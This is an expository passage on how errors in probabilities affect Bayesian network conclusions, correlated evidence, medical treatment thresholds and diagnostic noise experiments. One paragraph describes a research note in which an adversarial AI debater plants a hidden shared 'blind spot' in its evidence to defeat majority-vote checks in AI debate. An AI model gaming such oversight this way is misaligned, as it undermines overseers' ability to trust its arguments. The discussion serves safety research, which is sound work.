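If x is 0.01, the answer is 0.50, because "both up" and "both down" are equally probable. If x is 0.02, the answer is 0.67, and if x is 0, the answer is 0. An error of one percentage point in x can therefore change the answer from 0.50 to 0.

This formula is a one-way sensitivity function, which gives the probability of a conclusion in terms of a single parameter. The function has the same form in every Bayesian network:

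f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

This is because each complete state of the network uses only one entry from each table, so its probability contains x once, or 1 − x once, or neither. (If the variable has more than two values, the usual method is to scale its other probabilities in proportion so that the total stays 1.) The probability of the evidence is a sum of such products, so it is linear in x. The probability that the evidence and the conclusion are both true is linear in x for the same reason, and dividing it by the probability of the evidence gives f(x). In the lamp example, a = 0.99, b = 0, c = 0.98 and d = 0.01.

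The slope of the function is (ad − bc)/(cx + d)². *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) uses this formula as its basic measure of sensitivity. For the lamp at x = 0.01, the slope is about 25, so an error of 0.001 in x changes the answer by about 0.025. The slope never changes sign, so the highest and lowest values of the conclusion occur at the ends of the parameter's plausible range. Three values of f(x) are enough to determine the whole function, and programs such as *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* (2022) find its constants efficiently.

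The large slope comes from the evidence. Before anyone looks at the lamp, x has no effect on the probability that the downstairs switch is up, and an error in x changes the probability that the lamp is on by only 0.98 times the error. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012) show in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* that the slope never exceeds 1 when the sensitivity function is a straight line, as it is for any probability that is not conditioned on evidence. This is why the derivatives for the launch and the drug never exceeded 1. Improbable evidence can greatly magnify an error because updating divides by the probability of the evidence, which is only about 0.02 for the observation that the lamp is on.

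The effect of a small error in a probability can depend on that probability's value. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, contains a fictitious medical network that illustrates this. A patient has a raised level of calcium in the blood but is not in a coma. Let x be the probability that a patient with raised calcium and no brain tumour falls into a coma, which the network puts at 0.80. The probability that the patient who is not in a coma has a brain tumour is then about 0.0286/(1.0286 − x), or 0.125. *Sensitivity analysis*, by Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), uses the same numbers and gives x a plausible range of 0.75 to 0.85. Over that range, the probability of a tumour varies only from 0.10 to 0.16. But if x were 0.95, raising it by 0.04 would roughly double the probability of a tumour, from 0.36 to 0.74.

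Coupé and colleagues use these functions to choose which probabilities experts should refine. Experts are often reluctant to give exact probabilities, so the procedure starts with rough ones, and the experts refine only those with a large effect on the conclusion.

### Chan and Darwiche's bound

Calculating a sensitivity function requires the whole network. Chan and Darwiche found a limit that requires only two numbers, the parameter x and the conclusion's current probability p. For a parameter of a variable with two values, the slope of the sensitivity function satisfies

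|dp/dx| ≤ p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x))

The numerator is small for conclusions near 0 or 1, and the denominator is small for inputs near 0 or 1, so a conclusion is most fragile when it is near one half and the input is extreme. The lamp example has this combination, and its bound is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. The lamp's slope equals this bound, so no tighter general bound is possible. Renooij and van der Gaag extended the result to variables with more than two values.

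On the log-odds scale, the same bound means that the conclusion never moves faster than the parameter. Adding up the small changes gives a bound for changes of any size:

|change in the log-odds of the conclusion| ≤ |change in the log-odds of the parameter|

If an error changes a parameter's odds by some factor, it changes the odds of any conclusion by at most that factor. This is true for any number of variables, any arrangement of arrows in the network and any evidence. Suppose a conclusion has a calculated probability of 0.90, and one parameter is 0.20 when it should be 0.25. The parameter's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.33, so the correct probability of the conclusion is between 0.87 and 0.92.

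The bound can also show how accurate a parameter needs to be. Chan and Darwiche calculated how far a parameter can move without changing a conclusion's probability of 0.90 or 0.60 by more than 0.05. The table gives approximate ranges for three values of the parameter.

| Current parameter | Range that keeps a conclusion at 0.90 within 0.05 | Range that keeps a conclusion at 0.60 within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
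| 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.065 to 0.15 | 0.083 to 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0063 to 0.0158 | 0.0082 to 0.0122 |

Renooij and van der Gaag apply the same reasoning to verdicts. If a yes-or-no conclusion has a probability of 0.80, its odds must fall by a factor of 4 before the other answer becomes more likely. By their formula, a parameter of 0.10 can move anywhere between 0.027 and 0.31 without reversing the answer. (Their worked example gives 0.369 as the upper limit, which does not agree with the formula.)

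When the parameter that changes is the prior probability of the conclusion itself, the conclusion always moves by the full amount the bound allows. In the fire-alarm example, the small change in the prior probability of tampering multiplied both its prior odds and its final odds by about 1.85. Other conclusions usually move less. The same change lowered the probability of fire from 0.029 to 0.021, while the bound allowed anything from 0.016 to 0.053.

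The bound can be very cautious. In Chan and Darwiche's network, the probability of fire is 0.25 when there is smoke but no report of people leaving. Raising this to 0.50 triples the odds, so some parameter's odds must change by at least a factor of 3. Lowering the probability of smoke without a fire from 0.01 to 0.003 is enough, and changes the odds by a factor of 3.4. Getting the same result by changing the prior probability of tampering would mean raising it from 0.02 to 0.80, which changes the odds by a factor of almost 200. It takes the full network to see that the conclusion is fragile to errors in the smoke figure but robust to errors in the tampering figure.

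### Errors in several parameters

Testing one parameter at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, consider a fire-alarm network in which the probability of tampering is 2.87% when there is smoke and people are leaving. No change to a single entry in the alarm's probability table can lower this to 1%, but changing several entries together can. Lowering it to 2.5% requires changing the odds of one entry by a factor of 2.7, but a factor of only 1.6 is enough if all the entries change together.

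To limit the effect of such combined errors, Chan and Darwiche define a distance between two versions of a network, pr and Pr. For every complete state ω, they divide the state's probability in one version by its probability in the other. The distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio minus the logarithm of the smallest:

D = ln max pr(ω)/Pr(ω) − ln min pr(ω)/Pr(ω)

The odds of any conclusion, given any evidence, differ between the two versions by at most a factor of e^D. If only one table changes and its variable has two values, D is the largest change in log-odds among the table's entries. Errors in different rows of that table do not add up, because each row applies to a different combination of causes, and only one can occur at a time.

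When several tables contain errors, the total distance is at most the sum of the tables' distances, and it equals that sum if the tables have no variables in common. So if the odds for each entry in five tables are wrong by a factor of up to 1.5, the odds of a conclusion can be wrong by a factor of up to 7.6, the same as with the engineer's five likelihood ratios.

Typical errors do less damage than this worst case. To estimate their effect, van der Gaag and colleagues draw every parameter at random from a bell curve around its stated value, recalculate the conclusion and repeat this many times. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) calculates the variance directly instead of using random draws, for probabilities that do not depend on evidence. It tests the method on 70 published networks with 3 to 122 variables, and also calculates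 how much the variance would shrink if one parameter were known more precisely.

None of these methods accounts for an explanation that the network leaves out. Turing recognised this problem in the cipher calculation, which compared only a general rule that fixes VG with wholly random letters. The letters might have been fixed only for that day, and three messages from the same day were not enough to tell a daily rule from a permanent one. Leaving out an explanation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Correcting that to any positive number, however small, is an infinite change in log-odds, so Chan and Darwiche's bound does not limit how far the conclusion can move.

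## When errors in different subclaims are linked

Treating subclaims as independent also assigns zero probability, usually implicitly, to a single flaw making many of them wrong together. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 25 findings are correct, and each finding is wrong with probability 0.10. If the errors are independent, a majority of the findings will be wrong about 1.6 times in ten million. But if all 25 come from the same measuring device, and the only source of error is a fault in the device that makes them all wrong together, a majority will be wrong one time in ten.

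Most real cases fall in between. If a flaw that ruins all 25 findings has probability c, the conclusion is wrong with probability at least c, however many findings there are. The table compares errors in c, which is unstated, with errors in the 25 stated probabilities.

| Assumption | Probability that most findings are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, each with probability 0.10 | 0.00000016 |
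| Independent errors, each with probability 0.11 | 0.0000005 |
| Independent errors, each with probability 0.20 | 0.0004 |
| Each finding still wrong with probability 0.10, but c = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Each finding still wrong with probability 0.10, but c = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each finding still wrong with probability 0.10, and c = 0.10 | 0.10 |

Doubling all 25 stated error rates does less harm than adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared flaw. Independent errors would do as much harm as the faulty device only if each finding were wrong with probability 0.375.

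Checking findings in pairs can show whether their errors are independent or come from the same faulty device. Two findings are both wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they share the device. Checking them one at a time can't show this, because each is wrong 10% of the time either way. Checking pairs requires many past cases where the truth about both findings is known, and it may still miss a rare flaw. A flaw that occurs once in a thousand cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred cases.

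*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum note by an independent author, explains this problem for AI debate, where a majority vote over many pieces of evidence can make an argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method cannot verify independence, and the UK AI Security Institute includes the question in its research agenda. The note adds an example in which a debater supplies evidence with a hidden "blind spot" that makes all of it fail together, so the error rate stays the same however much evidence the debater adds.

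### The effective number of findings

Correlation measures how closely two errors are linked. If each finding is wrong with probability ε, and two given findings are both wrong with probability b, the correlation between their errors is

r = (b − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε))

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two findings are always wrong together.

Count each error as 1 and each correct finding as 0. One finding then has a variance of v = ε(1 − ε), and each pair of findings has a covariance of rv. The number of errors among n findings has a variance of nv + n(n − 1)rv, so the proportion of findings that are wrong has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent findings, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent findings:

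m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Number of findings | r = 0.01 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 20 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small for most people to notice, but with it even a billion findings provide no more information than 100 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same effect for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, and called the resulting limits "remarkably low".

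Panels of AI judges are often close to the limit set by correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from overusing one label, "contradiction". In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

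### The same correlation with different results

The effective number describes how much the proportion of errors varies, but it does not determine how often a majority is wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes this point to Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy.

The 25 findings can illustrate this with an error rate of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.10. Their effective number is about 7, and a majority of 7 independent findings would be wrong 0.3% of the time. The actual figure can be anything from zero to 6.4%:

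| How the errors occur | How often most findings are wrong |
|---|---|
| Five or six random findings are wrong on 45% of occasions, and none on the rest | Never |
| All 25 are wrong on 1.1% of occasions, and each is independently wrong 9% of the time on the rest | 1.1% |
| Thirteen random findings are wrong on 6.4% of occasions, and one or two on the rest | 6.4% |

As with the opponent in the drug example, a flaw does more harm if it ruins just enough findings to overturn the conclusion than if it ruins all the evidence at once. The forum note is therefore wrong to call its blind spot, which ruins all the evidence, the worst case for any given correlation.

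The note's general bound is valid, however. For a very large number of findings, the inequality it uses (Cantelli's) limits the majority's error rate to

rε(1 − ε) / (rε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²)

With ε = 0.10 and r = 0.10, the bound is 5.3%. According to the note, the bound is tight, meaning that some pattern of errors reaches it. At ε = 0.10, this is true only for correlations up to about 0.44, where the bound is 20%. Beyond that, the bound rises to 36% at r = 1, but the true worst case falls to 10%, because all the findings are then right or wrong together.

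The bound is therefore too cautious at high correlations, but this does not undermine the note's practical proposal, which is that a judge could estimate r from a debater's past debates and refuse to rely on a majority vote when the bound is too high. The note acknowledges that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

A shared influence can change the chance of each error without determining whether it occurs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model in which a hidden common factor makes all the agents more or less prone to error. Adding agents reduces the error rate of a majority vote towards zero if their errors are independent, but only to a fixed minimum if they share such a factor. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.4, the minimum is about 2%.

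Some links between errors make the combined judgment more accurate. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the extreme example of a jury in which a bare majority is right every time, and chance decides which jurors belong to it. With 25 jurors, each is right only 52% of the time. If the jurors were independent, the majority would be right about 58% of the time.

### Conditions that must all hold

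Positive correlation instead makes a conclusion that needs every subclaim more likely to hold, because when failures coincide, there are fewer occasions on which any subclaim fails. The launch probability was 0.60 with independent failures but would be 0.95 if the failures always coincided.

Suppose an occasional flaw makes everything fail at once, giving the failures a correlation of 0.10. The launch probability then rises only to 0.63. In the drug example, the same correlation raises the chance that the conclusion is wrong from 6 in 100,000 to about 530 in 100,000.

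Multiplying the probabilities of linked events can make a combination look much too rare, as when an expert witness at Sally Clark's trial treated two infant deaths in one family as unrelated. It can also make an impossible combination look likely. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an example of each error from number theory. A random whole number up to N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)².

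But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other links partly offset this. For instance, x and x + 2 cannot both be multiples of 3, so the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is lower than independence implies, and the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

Multiplying the probabilities for x and x + 1 as if they were independent gives the same estimate, which implies that infinitely many such pairs are prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the calculation assigned a probability of 1 to a false conclusion. They still consider independence a reasonable default when nothing is known about how two events are related, but the resulting probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility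 that someone will notice a link.

### Varied and repeated evidence

Scientists usually prefer getting the same result from different methods to repeating one method, because different methods are less likely to share a flaw. This is partly why estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, draw on several lines of evidence. The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy is the general claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

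*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) gives counterexamples. In one, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.50 predicts an effect that occurs with probability 0.90 if the hypothesis is true and 0.10 if it is false. An instrument for detecting the effect has a 0.20 chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise, it gives a positive report at random 20% of the time, whether or not the effect occurs. Two positive reports from one such instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it only to 0.77.

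This is because the first report is also evidence about the instrument. If the effect occurred, a positive report makes it more likely that the instrument works, so the probability of a second positive report is 0.64, compared with 0.36 for a new instrument. If the effect did not occur, an instrument that gave a positive report must be a randomiser, and the probability of a second positive report is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for a new instrument. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 if it comes from the same instrument and 2.25 if from a new one. In this model, two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments whenever the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable one gives a negative report, is more than one half.

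Claveau objected in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that unreliable instruments get stuck more often than they give random reports. A stuck instrument always gives the same report, so repeating the measurement adds nothing. With the numbers above, two positive reports from one instrument then give a probability of 0.65, while two from different instruments still give 0.77. How an unreliable instrument fails matters more here than a moderate error in a stated number. Raising the chance that the instrument is reliable from 0.20 to 0.25 would raise Bovens and Hartmann's 0.80 only to 0.82.

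Counterexamples also arise when unreliable sources are neither random nor stuck. In Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, reliable studies sometimes err and biased ones report too many positive results. Repeating a study with the same set-up is better than varying it if a positive report has a higher likelihood ratio from a biased study than from an unbiased one. Suppose an unbiased trial detects 80% of real effects and gives a false positive 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 16. If a sponsored trial detects every real effect, repetition is better when its false-positive rate is below 1/16, or about 6%. (Osimani and Landes give 21%, because their calculation uses 95% and 20% as the unbiased trial's rates.)

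In Claveau's model, making partly independent sources slightly more independent can weaken the confirmation they provide, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these cases result from an inconsistent measure of partial independence. They disappear under a simpler measure, but Bovens and Hartmann's original counterexamples remain.

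Variety can also mean testing different predictions of a hypothesis, and here the thesis can fail even for a source that is probably reliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider a source with a 0.75 chance of being reliable and a hypothesis whose predicted effects each occur 33% of the time if it is true and 1% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report about the same effect leaves it at 0.79, because this source always gives the same report about the same effect, whether it is reliable or stuck on one answer. If the second positive report is instead about a different effect, the probability falls to 0.67. Two rare effects are unlikely to occur together even if the hypothesis is true, so the probability that the source is stuck on "positive" rises from 0.39 to 0.67.

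Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. In the version with the most exceptions, more variety strengthens the confirmation for about three-quarters of the combinations of parameter values. They warn against treating such shares as probabilities, since some combinations may be much more common in practice than others.

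## Diagnosis and treatment decisions in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat, test or wait using probabilities they can only estimate roughly. An error in such a probability changes the treatment only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold. For treatment decisions, a simple formula gives that threshold.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit B compared with leaving the patient untreated, and treating a patient who does not have it causes a harm H. On average, treatment gains pB and costs (1 − p)H. These are equal when

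p = H / (H + B)

and the doctor should treat if the probability is higher than that. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the same threshold from Pauker and Kassirer's model. A benefit nine times as large as the harm gives a threshold of 10%, and a benefit four times as large gives 20%.

Suppose 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease (the test's sensitivity) and negative for 95% of those without it (its specificity). Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the other 980, 49 test positive. The probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease is therefore 18/67, or about 27%. The table shows how errors in the three inputs change this probability.

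| Correct inputs | Probability after a positive result | Treat if the threshold is 10%? | Treat if it is 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity 85% instead of 90% | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| Prior 1% instead of 2% | 15% | Yes | No |
| Specificity 90% instead of 95% | 16% | Yes | No |
| Prior 1% and specificity 90% | 8% | No | No |

The threshold can be wrong too. In terms of odds, the doctor should treat if

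prior odds × likelihood ratio × B/H > 1

so overestimating the benefit by some factor does exactly as much damage as overestimating the prior odds by that factor. With a threshold of 20%, the product in the example is 1/49 × 18 × 4, or about 1.5, and errors that overstate it by more than that reverse the verdict. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that patients weigh benefits and harms differently. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed has a threshold of 33% instead of 20%, and should decline the treatment at 27%.

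After a negative result, the probability of disease is 0.2%. Even if the correct prior were 20% rather than the stated 2%, that probability would be 2.6%, and the decision not to treat would not change.

The prior also determines whether the test is worth ordering. If the prior is 1% and the treatment threshold is 20%, even a positive result leaves the probability too low for treatment, so the test cannot affect the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* defines two thresholds, and below the lower one a doctor should neither test nor treat. In this example, the lower threshold is about 1.4% if the test has no risks or costs. A doctor who is unsure whether the prior is 1% or 2% therefore can't be sure the test is useful.

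The formula assumes that the benefit of treating a sick patient does not depend on the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk of that event is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. For example, if a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a clot is above 2.5%.

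### Toss-ups

A fragile verdict does not always matter much. If t is the threshold, the average gain from treating a patient is

pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H)(p − t)

The loss from a wrong decision is therefore proportional to the distance between the correct probability and the threshold. With B = 4 and H = 1, treating a patient whose correct probability is 15% loses 0.25, a quarter of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. Failing to treat a patient whose correct probability is 90% loses 3.5. Decision analysts call a choice close to the threshold a toss-up. A small error in the probability can reverse the choice, but neither option is much worse than the other.

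The formula also gives an upper limit on the loss from an error in the probability. If an estimate is off by e and this changes the decision, the correct probability is within e of the threshold, so the loss is at most (B + H)e. That loss is small when e is small and the stakes are moderate, but if B and H are measured in years of life, even a close decision can be worth careful thought.

### How accurate clinicians' estimates are

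Clinicians' probability estimates are often wrong by much more than a factor of two. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave descriptions of patients to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The table shows their median estimates and, in brackets, the ranges an expert panel derived from published research.

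| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

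The likelihood ratio that a practitioner implicitly assigned to a test result is their odds of disease after the test divided by their odds before it. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9, the same as in the research. The final estimate was still far too high because practitioners overestimated the chance of infection before the test. The patient had no pain or difficulty urinating, so an infection was very unlikely. For a positive stress test, the median was 21 instead of 2.0 to 2.7, so practitioners overestimated both the prior probability and the strength of the evidence. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, as if the result was uninformative.

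Whether these errors lead to wrong treatment depends on the treatment threshold. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics. The correct probability was between 10% and 19%, so prescribing was right if the threshold is 10% but wrong if it is 20%. After a positive urine culture, 71% would have prescribed antibiotics, although the correct probability was at most 8.3%. Prescribing at that probability is justified only if the benefit of treating an infected patient is at least eleven times the harm of treating an uninfected one.

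Practitioners may not base diagnosis and treatment decisions on probabilities at all, and Morgan and colleagues heard remarks suggesting this. One question in the survey required only arithmetic: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, how likely is a person with a positive result to have the disease? The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%.

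Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, found the same tendency among 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The median estimate was more than ten times too high in 13 of 18 comparisons. But at least one of the reference values is doubtful. Ataç and colleagues put the probability of COVID-19 at about 50% before a PCR test and 0.04% after a negative result, which would require the test to miss fewer than one infection in 2,000. Swab tests miss far more than that, so the physicians' estimate of 50% after a negative result was less wrong than it appears. The reference values for chest X-rays in diagnosing pneumonia also differ between the two surveys. They imply a likelihood ratio for a positive result of about 2.6 in the American survey and about 1.3 in the Turkish one, so even estimates taken from research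 can differ by a factor of two.

### Language models' estimates

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave each of the American survey's cases 100 times to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It got the arithmetic question right, and its median estimate for breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 8%, within the evidence range. But after a positive stress test it answered 69%, almost the same as the clinicians' 70%. A doctor who asked GPT-4 for a second opinion on that case would have become more confident in a wrong answer, because GPT-4 made the same error as the clinicians.

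A model's probabilities can be reliable for one task and unreliable for another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) evaluated several models that attach a probability to each answer. One of them, Jev, gave probabilities that were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on descriptions of patients. A hospital would therefore have to choose and check a threshold separately for each model and task.

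Errors can also persist from one estimate to the next. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate repeatedly whether intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When their main model, Qwen3-8B, was told that the previous estimate had been 90% instead of 10%, with the same current evidence, its new estimate was 26 percentage points higher on average. Seeing its actual previous estimate made its next one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Seven other open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also became less accurate on average. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the leading models and ranked patients only slightly better than chance to begin with, so stronger models may behave differently.

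### Noise experiments on diagnostic networks

A doctor needs only a few probabilities to interpret one test, while a diagnostic network can require thousands. Researchers have tested how accurate these probabilities must be by adding random noise to them and measuring how much worse the diagnoses become.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson 2013, first presented in 1990) tested a program that distinguishes 63 diseases of the lymph system. The original program ranked the correct disease first in 98% of 60 classic cases. Ng and Abramson then added noise from a bell curve to every conditional probability. Accuracy fell to 90% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, to 78% at 0.025, and to 37% at 0.25.

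*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder: A Follow-up Study* reversed this finding a year later. It left probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged and added the noise to the log-odds of the others, so that probabilities near 0 or 1 moved less. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% when the standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 or less, and was 90% at 0.25.

The same standard deviation adds much less noise in the second study, because a change of 0.1 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 by only 0.025. For probabilities near one half, a standard deviation of 0.025 in the first study, where accuracy was 78%, is therefore comparable to 0.1 in the second, where it was 96%. Most of the remaining difference in accuracy probably comes from the extreme probabilities. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.006 can change a likelihood ratio sixfold, and raising one from 0 makes a disease possible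 again after the evidence has ruled it out.

The program still needed reasonable probabilities. When Ng and Abramson replaced the conditional probabilities with random ones, it could hardly distinguish the diseases. Diagnoses that depended on a single finding were also more sensitive to noise than those that combined many. The program recognised hairy cell leukaemia only by its hairy cells, so noise in the probabilities for that finding was enough to make it miss the disease.

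*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) found much greater robustness in networks for liver and bile disease. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper originally from 1996, describes the noise experiment in detail. The researchers took three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, from a larger network, which they also used to generate artificial patients. They revealed each patient's findings in five phases, from the first complaints to biopsies. They added noise separately to three kinds of probability: that a disease causes a finding, that a finding appears without any of the listed causes, and that a patient has a disease before any findings are known. In all, they ran 273 versions of the networks.

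Even the smallest noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of 1 on the base-10 log-odds scale, a factor of ten in the odds. That is about nine times the largest log-odds noise in the Pathfinder follow-up. With this much noise, a probability of 0.80 has about one chance in three of ending up below 0.29 or above 0.98. Yet the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. Noise in the probabilities that link diseases to findings did the most harm.

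The way Henrion and colleagues scored the networks is part of the explanation. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. One network always gives 0.70, and another gives 1 half the time and 0.40 the other half. Both average 0.70, so both get the same score, 0.58. But a doctor with a threshold of 0.50 would treat every patient when using the first network and only half of them when using the second. The average squared error would differ, at 0.21 for the first network and 0.30 for the second. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy network can score higher under their method because its probabilities differ from the correct ones.

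The correct probabilities were also often close to 0 or 1, where errors in log-odds have little effect. With all the findings available, the networks without noise gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Because the noise was independent for each number, many of the errors could cancel out. Nearly all the clinicians' errors in the surveys went in the same direction, and Henrion and colleagues did not test errors of that kind.

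Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, objected to both the noise and the score. Very large log-odds noise pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1. Kipersztok and Wang argued that comparisons may be valid only when the noise is too small to do this, which excludes every noise level that Henrion and colleagues used. They also proposed scoring networks by how they rank the likely causes. In their preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing aircraft system faults, some of the networks were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

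A later replication supports the criticism of the score. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (Oniśko and Druzdzel, 2024) repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network for 11 liver diseases, using the records of 699 real patients. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose as noise was added, probably because the noise raised the low prior probabilities of the diseases. But the order of the most probable diseases changed in individual patients.

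Oniśko and Druzdzel added noise to the probabilities in Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks and counted correct diagnoses. Accuracy fell in all eight as noise increased. They conclude that noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2, equivalent to a factor of 1.6 in the odds, does little harm, although they tested noise levels only in steps of 0.5. In Hepar II, noise in the probabilities for laboratory results reduced accuracy the most.

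Making the probabilities too extreme, as overconfident experts do, reduced accuracy very little, while making them too moderate reduced it most. This result concerns which disease ranks first, and overconfidence could still do harm when a doctor compares a probability with a treatment threshold.

A diagnostic system can rank diseases in the same order even after its probabilities change a lot. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) had a language model build a diagnostic network, including its probabilities. The network was overconfident, and correcting this meant dividing its log-probabilities by about 5. With two candidate diseases, that correction turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.7 but leaves their order unchanged.

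Saley and colleagues also replaced parts of the network with versions derived from a million synthetic patient records. Their performance score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct diagnosis, so a perfect score is 1. With a small language model interviewing simulated patients, the score was 0.54 after they corrected the list of symptoms and risk factors, 0.67 after they also corrected the connections, and 0.70 after they also corrected the probabilities. Correcting the probabilities last may understate their importance. Still, they had plenty of room to improve, because the language model's original estimates of how often each disease causes each symptom were only slightly closer to the records than random numbers from a fitted bell curve. Henrion and colleagues had also concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections matters much more than precise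 probabilities.

### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

Health systems also have to decide which treatments to pay for, using uncertain estimates of how well a treatment works, how long patients live and how much their care costs. Analysts combine these into a net benefit:

net benefit = λ × (gain in quality-adjusted life years) − (extra cost)

A quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent. λ is the most the health system will pay for one. The treatment is cost-effective if its net benefit is positive.

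Errors in several estimates can combine, so probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the estimates at once. Analysts draw every estimate at random, as van der Gaag and colleagues did for networks, calculate the net benefit, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs with a positive net benefit is the probability that the treatment is cost-effective.

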